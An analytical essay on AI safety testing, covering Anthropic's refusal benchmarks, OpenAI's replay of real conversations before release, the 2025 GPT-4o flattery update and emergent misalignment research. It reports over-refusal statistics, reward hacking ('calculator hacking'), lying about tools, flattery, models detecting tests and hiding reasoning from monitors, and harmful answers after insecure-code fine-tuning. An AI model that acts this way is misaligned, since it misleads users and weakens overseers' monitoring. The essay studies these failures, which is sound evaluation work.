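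The two sets differ in language as well as difficulty, but language doesn't explain the reversal. Opus 4.6 refused more often than Sonnet 4.5 in all seven languages. In English alone, the models' order on the harder set is the reverse of their order on the baseline, apart from a tie between Haiku and Sonnet.

A more serious complication is that the harder set left out explosives, and Anthropic suggests this partly explains why Opus 4.6 did better on it, because the model treated that topic with unusual caution. If the 15 baseline topics have equal numbers of prompts, refusing about 5% of the harmless English questions about explosives would account for the whole difference between Opus 4.6's 0.37% and Sonnet 4.5's 0.04%. The two models would then be level on the other 14 topics.

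So the baseline may show only that Sonnet 4.5 was better on one topic. The other half of the reversal holds, because leaving out one topic in 15 can't turn Sonnet's refusal rate of 0.04% into 8.50%.

Anthropic traced Sonnet 4.5's refusals to the justifications users gave for their requests. In its example, a user claims to be a medical student preparing a case presentation, describes the hospital, the supervisor and the textbooks already read, then asks for common symptoms of chemical exposure. Sonnet 4.5 declined to give diagnostic criteria and cited the detailed set-up as one reason for concern. Opus 4.6 answered the question.

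The added justifications made the questions much harder for Sonnet 4.5 but no harder for Opus 4.6. The Rasch model, which gives each language model a single ability, rules out this kind of result.

Which model refuses fewer legitimate questions in practice depends on how often people justify their questions at length. Based on the English figures, Sonnet 4.5 would refuse fewer if less than about 4% of harmless questions on sensitive topics came with an elaborate justification. If Opus 4.6's baseline refusals were mostly about explosives, the threshold is lower for other topics. Neither set can show which model refuses fewer in practice, because Anthropic did not sample either in proportion to real traffic.

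The violative half of the harder set was hardly any harder than the baseline. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6's harmless rate fell from 99.64% on the baseline to 99.18% on the harder prompts. In English alone, though, the model's baseline rate was 99.11%, slightly below its rate on the harder prompts. The other three models scored between 0.2 and 0.4 percentage points lower on the harder set than on the English baseline.

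Testing only in English, even with 140,000 prompts, also hid a difference between users of different languages. On the baseline, Opus 4.6 refused 1.06% of harmless requests in Hindi and 1.09% in Arabic, nearly three times its rate in English.

### A new topic and Claude Mythos Preview

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview added another topic to the baseline, illegal and controlled substances, with a much larger effect. It also tested disordered eating separately from suicide and self-harm, and merged two tests on child safety. Mythos Preview gave harmless responses to 97.84% of violative requests, compared with 99.27% for Opus 4.6.

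Anthropic attributes the gap almost entirely to the new topic, drugs. Mythos Preview failed to respond appropriately to more than 25% of the prompts about drugs, while Opus 4.6 failed on less than 5%. Anthropic's later cards count 16 topics. If each topic has the same number of prompts, a gap of 20 points in one topic lowers the overall score by 1.25 points, which would account for most of the actual difference of 1.43 points. On the same assumption, drugs accounted for at least 70% of all Mythos Preview's failures.

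The harder set had no prompts about drugs. Anthropic ran it again with 1,000 prompts per topic instead of 5,000, and Mythos Preview scored 99.14% and Opus 4.6 scored 99.19%. Each figure has a margin of error of 0.11 points, so the test showed no difference between the two models, even though one failed on a quarter of drug requests and the other on less than a twentieth.

In February, Anthropic reported a failure rate of 0.36% for Opus 4.6 on the baseline. In April, the same model's rate was 0.73%. If the topics are of equal size, drug prompts could explain up to 0.31 percentage points of the rise, though other routine changes to the test may also have contributed. The model had probably been failing on some of these requests all along, but the earlier test had no prompts that could show it.

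The case shows a large test missing failures on a topic it left out. It is much weaker evidence on whether to retire a saturated test, because the drug prompts were new, not old ones that Anthropic had dropped and later needed. Anthropic found the problem because it decided to test another topic, and the February baseline would have missed it even if Anthropic had kept that test unchanged.

The case also doesn't show harm from a request that looks innocent, because the drug prompts ask for things that Anthropic's policy forbids. They are contested prompts, and even a tester who cared only about obvious misuse would have had good reason to include them. The 25% failure rate doesn't show how often users encountered such failures. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive computer security work, and they had little reason to ask it about drugs.

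Over-refusal moved in the opposite direction. Mythos Preview refused only 0.06% of the harmless baseline prompts, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6. Someone who looked only at harmless requests would have seen a clear improvement, and the harder set would have shown no offsetting decline.

### Anthropic drops the harder set and keeps the baseline

Anthropic retired the harder set in May 2026, three months after introducing it. In its card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic explained that recent models had quickly reached scores at or near the maximum on both halves, and that the set had added little to what the smaller baseline showed. It said that policy experts could keep the test informative better by updating the baseline by hand than by relying on automatic style changes.

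This was the reverse of OpenAI's plan, but the failure of Anthropic's set is poor evidence against OpenAI's. Anthropic rejected prompts that it had generated and then disguised. OpenAI's harder set comes from real conversations, and it had shown where GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o.

Anthropic also changed the grader that scores the baseline, from Claude Sonnet 4 to the more capable Opus 4.6. The old grader tended to give extreme scores and sometimes scored moderate violations as harmless. Under the updated test, Mythos Preview's harmless rate fell again, to 97.23%, and Sonnet 4.6's fell from 98.53% to 98.18%. Other updates may account for part of these drops. Still, a test can look saturated partly because its grader misses less obvious failures, and a developer who retires the test at that point will not discover them.

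Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, still report the baseline, for 16 topics in seven languages. The table gives each model's result from the card that introduced that model. The last three rows give results without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation.

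| Model | Date of card | Harmless responses to violative requests | Refusals of benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 99.64% | 0.68% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 97.84% | 0.06% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 97.98% | 0.36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 96.34% | 0.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 94.67% | 0% |

The failure rate on violative requests rose from about one in 280 to one in 19 in seven months, on a test that Anthropic had called nearly saturated. Part of the rise comes from the new topics and the stricter grader rather than from changes in the models. Comparisons within a single card mostly avoid this problem and also show declines. Opus 5 scored 1.1 points below Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 scored 1.7 points below Opus 5.

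Drugs were again the main reason in both cases, and disordered eating, which had received its own test in April, also contributed. In one of the Fable 5.1 failures, the model declined to name a dose for an injection but then gave specific details about how to inject more safely. Anthropic says it grades this test strictly on purpose, and that many of the responses it counted as failures actively discouraged drug use. The 5.3% failure rate therefore doesn't mean the model gave seriously dangerous help that often.

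The figures also describe the bare model, which many people never use. With the system prompt from Anthropic's chatbot, Fable 5.1's harmless rate was 99.53%. A developer who builds on the bare model without adding safety instructions gets behaviour closer to the lower figure measured without that prompt, although the test leaves out further safeguards that Anthropic applies in production.

Anthropic released the next version in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the new system card and lists a section on safeguards and harmlessness. Anthropic had reported the baseline for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in that section, so it probably still uses the baseline, though the heading alone doesn't confirm this.

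### Whether to retire a saturated test

OpenAI was right that a test near its maximum can't show much improvement. A model that passes 99.6% of the prompts can gain at most 0.4 percentage points, and differences that small are often noise. Publishing such a score can also mislead readers, who may take it as evidence that the model is almost perfectly safe. A developer with limited time has good reason to spend it on prompts where the model still fails.

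But the same test has plenty of room to show a decline, and needs few samples to do so. Suppose a model fails on 0.4% of prompts. In 10,000 responses, that is about 40 failures, and chance typically moves the count by about 6. If the next model fails on 1.4%, the tester will see about 140 failures, far more than chance would explain. On a test that the model passes half the time, the same one-point decline raises the count from 5,000 to 5,100, which is harder to detect because chance typically moves that count by about 50.

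If a change affects easy and hard prompts alike, a defender of retirement could fairly object that this comparison favours the easy test. A model that has become less careful in general should get worse on difficult prompts too, probably by much more than one point, so the harder test would catch the problem first. The objection fails when a change affects only the easy prompts, and Anthropic's results show that performance on the two can diverge. Opus 4.6's early trouble with images appeared in the ordinary benign prompts.

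OpenAI's models have also fallen from near-perfect scores. According to *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on that model's system card, GPT-5.4-Thinking scored 99.8% on one of OpenAI's tests and GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%, so the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7%. OpenAI didn't describe exactly what the test measured, and the commentary treats 99.8% as too high for a realistic test. Even an unrealistic test can show that something has changed, but it shows little about how much the change matters to users.

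Keeping an old test also takes relatively few prompts. Anthropic's baseline had 6,000 prompts when the harder set had 140,000, and even with seven languages it needed far fewer new ones. It takes more effort for policy experts to keep the test up to date, but their work also made it useful. They added explosives and drugs to the small handwritten set first, and the large automatic one still included neither when Anthropic reported its results.

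It is therefore better to stop using a saturated test to rank models but to keep running it and publish the results by topic. An average over 16 topics can hide a serious problem in one of them. A model that fails on a quarter of drug requests and on nothing else would still average about 98.4%.

If a developer can run only one of the two tests, the choice depends on what it has to decide. A developer looking for the next weakness to fix will learn more from OpenAI's difficult conversations. One about to release a model with changed training also needs the old prompts, mainly to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working.

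Neither company's standard test covers the requests that make up most of a chatbot's traffic. Even Anthropic's benign prompts are about sensitive subjects such as weapons and discrimination, so a model could pass all of them and still give harmful advice to someone planning a road trip. OpenAI has since started testing new models on a representative sample of ordinary conversations before release.

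## OpenAI's replay of ordinary conversations before release

OpenAI calls this test Deployment Simulation. The company takes recent conversations between users and an existing model, removes the last reply and has the unreleased model write a new one. The conversations include ordinary requests in roughly the proportion that users make them, so the test covers inputs that a set of contested prompts leaves out. OpenAI introduced the method in June 2026 in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment*. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports how well the method's forecasts matched the models' behavior after release.

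### How the replay works

The researchers draw user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. They delete everything after each chosen message, and the candidate model writes the next reply under conditions as close as possible to those of the real service.

An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers add any important ones to their list of categories, write grading instructions for each category and then freeze those instructions. They use the share of new replies that the grader places in a category as their forecast of how often that failure will occur after release.

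If OpenAI releases the model, the researchers run the same graders on its real conversations. They check whether they missed a type of failure, whether they correctly forecast if each known failure would become more or less common, and how close the forecast rates were to the real ones.

Williams and colleagues tried this on the GPT-5 series, using only "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Of the 20 categories they tracked, 11 were forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies.

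For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at the results. They reconstructed the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 afterwards.

### Turning challenging prompts into a forecast

The researchers compared the replay with OpenAI's challenging prompts, the difficult real conversations that replaced its saturated standard set. Models fail on these far more often than in daily use, so the failure rate can't serve directly as a forecast. To predict direction, the researchers simply checked whether the new model failed on more or fewer of the prompts than the previous one. To predict a rate, they fitted a line for each category:

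log(q) = α log(x) + β

Here x is the share of challenging prompts that a model fails, and q is its failure rate in real use. The researchers estimated α and β from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then used GPT-5.4's result as x. They added 0.5 to every failure count because zero has no logarithm.

Three models are very few for estimating two numbers, and the conversion could go badly wrong. Across the three older models, the real rate of forbidden sexual content was lower when the failure rate on challenging prompts was higher, so the fitted α was about −1. GPT-5.4 failed on more of these prompts than GPT-5.2 (6.7% against 3.9%), so the formula predicted that failures in real use would fall, but they rose.

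OpenAI never meant these prompts to predict rates, so the poor rate forecasts are not very surprising. It is fairer to test whether the prompts predict if a rate will rise or fall from one model to the next, because anyone who compares two models' scores in a system card makes a similar inference.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues focused on failures whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. In the categories that both methods covered, the replay gave the right direction for 12 of 13 such changes, and the challenging prompts did so for seven. Across all 20 categories, the replay gave the right direction for 84% of changes of that size.

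Extremism accounts for much of the gap. All four models passed every challenging prompt about extremism, so their scores tied in all three comparisons, and the researchers counted the ties as misses. Without extremism, the replay was right in nine of ten cases and the challenging prompts in seven. If small changes are included, the two methods are almost level, with the replay right in 17 of 24 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

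The ties were still a failure of the test. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the real rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies while the score stayed at 100%. The test's prompts were chosen for their difficulty, but they had become saturated in this category and could not show the rise.

The table shows the forecasts for GPT-5.4 in the nine comparable categories and in four others. All figures are failures per 100,000 replies.

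| Category | GPT-5.2, real use | Forecast from challenging prompts | Forecast from replay | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 47.6 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 18.6 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 23.7 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
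| Non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 0.7 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | – | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | – | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | – | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | – | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay was closer than the challenging prompts in six of the nine comparable categories. To test the difference, the researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual result. If the forecast rate is p and the grader marks K of N real replies, the score is

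−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p))

A lower score is better. The researchers tried all 512 combinations of signs for the nine differences in score between the two methods. In 24 of these, the average favoured the replay at least as much as the observed average did, which gives p = 0.0469. Nearly all of the replay's advantage came from the sexual content, non-violent wrongdoing and extremism categories.

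That p-value is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, and those gave p = 0.135. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. These gave p = 0.006. After seeing the results, they found and corrected an error that had made the challenging prompts look worse than they were, which raised p to 0.0469. Williams and colleagues say the result should not count as confirmatory.

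On average over the 20 categories, the replay predicted GPT-5.4's failure rates slightly less accurately than a no-change forecast, which assumed they would match GPT-5.2's real rates (p = 0.6567), although the replay was closer in 11 categories. It did worst by comparison on fabricated facts, where it forecast less than half the real rate. Without that category, it would have been more accurate on average. The no-change forecast also depends on ordinary traffic, since a developer has to measure the old model's failures in real use. But it cannot predict a change, whereas the replay forecast the new rate of lying about tools almost exactly when that rate tripled.

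The replay was closer than the no-change forecast in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. The comparison on the 11 favours the replay, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories picked for having changed.

A tester can't pick categories that way before release, but can look for large changes in the simulation. In the published figures for forbidden content, the simulated rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of 27 cases. The real rate moved in the same direction in ten of those 12, and by a factor of at least 1.5 in seven. A large simulated change is therefore a good reason to investigate, though it will often overstate the real change.

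OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times across all 60 forecasts for the three models, which means forecasting 15 or 6.7 when the true rate is 10. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was too low in eight of the 11 categories of forbidden or harmful content, which made the model look safer than it was. One of the largest errors was for encouraging emotional reliance, where the true rate was three times the forecast.

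### Calculator hacking

The largest error was for a behaviour that OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model opens its web browsing tool, uses it only to do a calculation, and behaves as though it had searched for something. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. The user may have asked an ordinary question, so a tester who looked only at requests would have had no reason to pick it.

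The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulation of that model's release and found that the audit would have revealed the problem before release. This is the best evidence that replaying ordinary conversations can expose a failure nobody had thought to test for. But it is only one case, the behaviour was fairly common, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit.

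The audit found no new type of misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. If it catches every type that appears at least ten times in the 700,000 conversations, finding none rules out, with 95% confidence, new types that occur in more than about one reply in 35,000. The audit didn't look for new types of forbidden content.

The method did much worse at estimating how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, down from 11.0 for GPT-5.2, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

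To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Users' requests were the same in the simulation and in reality, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulated conditions. Those conditions caused most of the largest errors. If they had matched the real service exactly, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation ran the model on different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they say they have since fixed.

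### Whether models recognise the replay as a test

A model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this in GPT-5.2 by comparing real and replayed conversations with six groups of conventional tests. These included tests of scheming, reward hacking, coding and mathematics.

OpenAI gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It classed 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests. OpenAI then searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was in an alignment test. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones and 26.8% of the scheming tests. Reasoning about graders or oversight more generally, which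 OpenAI calls metagaming, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of replayed ones and up to 76% of the conventional tests.

The classifier's reasoning suggests that it relied largely on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer as "solution.py". A model that can identify a test when asked may not notice one while working, and the much lower figures for spontaneous comments support this.

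The comparison also left out the challenging prompts. OpenAI notes that many of its conventional evaluations come from real traffic and don't have this problem. The results therefore strongly support using real conversations, but they don't show that ordinary conversations are better than difficult ones.

### The same method with public conversations

Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private traffic, so the team repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat. WildChat's creators collected the conversations in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to share their chats.

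Williams and colleagues' predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would fail less often in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This result is modest but useful, given that the conversations were two to three years old.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the work to more OpenAI models. They found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1's replies to public WildChat prompts at a rate similar to that in real use. An outside tester could therefore have found it without access to private conversations.

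Forecasts from WildChat were much less accurate for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to longer tasks with tools, such as misreporting finished work. The average error in those categories was about 37 times that in the others. A few very large errors probably raised that average, because 95% of all the WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11. Two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting, so they show little about how a model handles a long task.

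Most outsiders can't read a model's chain of thought. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. Eleven of these models had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial conversations to draw out serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked the 11 models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.973.

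This supports using contested prompts, at least for ranking models. If everyday chats and deliberately difficult scenarios give the same order, a tester who wants only the order can use either. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest a less favourable explanation, that common faults such as invented facts may largely determine Petri's overall scores. They also worry that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the comparison with o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

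### What the replay leaves out

The sample represents only part of OpenAI's traffic. Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, requests through the API (which other companies use to build products), conversations with attached files, temporary chats, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The main study also left out Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A good forecast for ordinary ChatGPT conversations puts no limit on the failure rate in unsampled traffic, such as conversations in an app that another company built.

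A forecast can match the outcome even when the graders are wrong, because the same grader marks both the simulated and the real replies and would overlook the same kinds of harm in each. Several of the deception categories also depend on the chain of thought revealing what the model intended. Future models may reason less openly, and the graders would then miss more deception.

The replay regenerates one reply in a conversation with the old model and leaves the rest unchanged. The researchers tried simulating several turns and found no meaningful improvement. People may still use a new model differently, particularly if it can do things the old one couldn't. Failure rates also drifted while a single model was in service, often by more than they changed between successive models. The researchers suggest sampling only the most recent conversations to reduce this problem.

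Rare failures are harder to detect. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000. If a catastrophe happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million would miss it about 90% of the time. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations, as in importance sampling.

OpenAI presents the replay as an addition to adversarial testing. OpenAI still wants adversarial tests for severe harms that almost never occur in ordinary traffic, and for dangers from new abilities, which old conversations may never bring out. Both reasons are sound. The replay also counts every reply in a category equally, so a change in the rate doesn't show whether failures have become more serious.

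### What became of the forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI began publishing estimates from representative prompts before it had fully tested the method. It included estimates for forbidden content in its GPT-5.4 card in March 2026. The comparison with real use given above comes from the later study.

In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* reported results from both kinds of test. GPT-5.5 failed on 17.8% of the challenging prompts about harassment and on an estimated 0.056% of turns in the replay of ordinary conversations, a rate about 320 times lower.

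OpenAI called the replay experimental and said its estimates sometimes had significant biases. The challenging prompts had problems too. GPT-5.5's score on hate dropped from 94.3% to 86.8%, and OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, a use its policies allow.

No one has been able to check fairly whether the GPT-5.5 forecasts held, because OpenAI changed the simulation so much that, as it explained in the GPT-5.6 card in July, the old estimates and the new measurements were not comparable. The harassment forecast fell from 56 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5 to 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the next series. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the new software, it found no significant difference in harassment. Most of the drop therefore probably came from changes in measurement or traffic rather than from the model.

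OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about as much forbidden content overall as GPT-5.5. It expected sexual content to rise by 40%, to about 0.07% of turns, and harmful mental-health replies to fall by a similar proportion. It treated a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. At that threshold, testing ten unchanged categories would produce about one false alarm on average, and OpenAI did not correct for this.

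OpenAI also had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations and found median errors of a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These errors measure how closely the simulation imitates the real service. They don't measure how well it forecasts, because the model and the users' requests were already known.

One forecast in that card has some support. OpenAI had also begun to replay its employees' work with Codex, where a single task can involve hundreds of commands. An unreleased model running these on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict, so a second model imitates the response to each command. This second model can consult the original session, a copy of the code and records of past commands. From this replay, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would be more likely than GPT-5.5 to take serious actions that users would object to. When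 it monitored real use inside the company, it found an increase of similar size.

The safety and alignment chapters of the September GPT-6 Astra card contain no new forecasts for ordinary ChatGPT conversations and no check of the July forecasts. Two October documents, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), list tests with challenging prompts in their model-safety chapters but none with representative prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, has section headings on internal deployment and deception, but the headings don't show whether the ChatGPT forecasts have returned.

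OpenAI did keep the replay of employees' coding work, and the Astra card reports results for 54,218 tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misaligned actions in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

The improvement may be smaller than those counts suggest. Astra showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, so this simulation was less convincing than the replay of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI still found 57% fewer serious flags for Astra after excluding tasks in which either model showed this awareness. But the monitor relied on the chain of thought to identify misbehaviour, and OpenAI reports in the same card that Astra is less likely than earlier models to reveal incriminating information there. Some of the drop could therefore come from misbehaviour that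 the monitor no longer detects.

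## Two training changes that altered answers to ordinary questions

Developers often retrain their models, and a change meant to improve one kind of answer can alter others that nobody thought to check. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it flatter its users. Two months earlier, researchers had reported that training a model to write insecure code also led it to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The questions were harmless in both cases, but the tests would have missed the bad answers for different reasons.

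### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a ChatGPT model, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns about mental health, emotional reliance and risky behaviour.

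By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains these updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also gave the model fresher data and changed how the model used memory.

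OpenAI had tested these changes separately, and each looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, so the ratings probably made the model more inclined to agree. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

An invented example shows how several acceptable changes can add up to a bad one. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering reply two points above the honest one. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, the honest reply wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. Cutting the main signal's weight to 70% shrinks the lead to 0.1. A second cut of the same size puts the honest reply behind by 0.2, and training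 then favours flattery.

OpenAI's account includes no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it remains uncertain how much of the problem the ratings caused.

### What OpenAI checked before release

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | OpenAI reported no failure |
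| Conversations with expert testers | How the model behaves in practice | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

In an A/B test, some users get the new model while others keep the old one, and the developer compares the results. This check included ordinary conversations, but it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had just added to training, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well on it.

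The expert testers came closest to finding the problem. They reported that the behaviour felt off, but they didn't name a fault or measure how often it occurred. OpenAI had not asked them to look for flattery, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

OpenAI then had to decide whether those impressions justified holding back an update that had done well in its evaluations and A/B test. It released the update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The choice had some justification, since experienced testers may dislike any change of style, and a company that stopped every release over a vague objection would release very little. But the testers were also the only people in the process who could notice a fault that no test checked for.

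OpenAI had known about the risk. Its Model Spec discouraged flattery, and staff had discussed the problem in GPT-4o for some time. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance and mirroring, in which a model imitates the user. But OpenAI had not yet turned any of this work into a test that a model had to pass before release.

The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mostly to track progress. It reviewed general behaviour less formally than recognised safety risks, and it had not made personal advice a main focus, although many people had started using ChatGPT for it. OpenAI did not announce the update in advance because it expected the changes to be fairly subtle.

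OpenAI promised to add a check for flattery to its release tests and to let problems of behaviour or personality block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. This policy would have applied to the April decision.

### How OpenAI measured flattery afterwards

By August 2025, OpenAI was measuring flattery with a fixed test and estimating it from real use. The fixed test used messages that resembled real traffic and might draw out a bad response. On this test, where lower scores are better, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its thinking model 0.040.

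OpenAI also graded a random sample of the fast model's replies in early A/B tests. Compared with the latest GPT-4o, flattery was 69% less common in replies to free users and 75% less common in replies to paying users. The same model had scored 64% lower on the fixed test, so the improvement was similar on the selected messages and in ordinary traffic.

These percentages don't show how common flattery was. A 69% reduction would leave flattery in 3.1% of replies if GPT-4o had flattered users in 10% of them, or in 0.31% if it had done so in 1%. The comparison also used that summer's GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn.

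OpenAI used a flattery score as a reward signal when training GPT-5 but did not say whether the same grader produced the test results. If the same grader did, some of the gain could come from the model learning that grader's preferences. The April update had gone wrong in a similar way, with users' ratings used both to train the model and to test it.

### Missing categories and missing samples

The A/B test in April gave OpenAI the right inputs, a sample of ordinary conversations, but OpenAI had no grader that counted flattery as a failure. A larger test would have estimated users' approval more precisely but still not measured flattery.

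If a grader catches only a share s of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate from n clean samples rises from about 3/n to about 3/(s × n). If s = 0, the bound is infinite, and grading any number of conversations gives no evidence about the fault.

Replaying ordinary conversations before release has the same limit. A reply that praises someone's reckless plan to quit a job may not break any content rule, so a grader looking only for forbidden content would pass it. The automated audit for unlisted misbehaviour helps only if the auditing model classifies the behaviour as bad.

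A better grader can't fix a test that lacks the relevant prompts. Suppose a tester has an excellent flattery grader but uses it only on requests for weapons or stolen passwords. The model refuses nearly all of them, and the grader finds no flattery because no prompt asks for an opinion on a poem or a quarrel. The tester needs to include prompts like these to detect flattery.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

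In the second case, described in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of examples. It then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to those examples. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues mention answers that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for wiping out humanity. *Nature* published a later version of the Betley paper, *Training Large Language Models on Narrow Tasks Can Lead to Broad Misalignment*, in January 2026.

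The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for help with Python programs, each paired with code containing a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the replies did not warn them about the flaws. In an example from *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a user asks for a web form where people can enter a short biography, their location and their website. A safety tester would have no reason to call that request contested.

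The researchers used control models to find out what caused the change. One was trained on secure code, and another on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as checking that a security scanner could detect the flaws. According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), neither control showed the same broad misbehaviour, so neither training on code nor training on flawed code that users had requested for such a purpose was enough to cause it. The secure-code control is only a loose match, because Domingues and colleagues found that it shares less than 5% of its prompts with the insecure set.

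The best-known results come from eight open questions. One offers to grant the model a wish, another asks what it would do as ruler of the world, and others ask for a quick way to make money or mention feeling bored. The model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, but Betley and colleagues had picked those eight questions after seeing that the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance.

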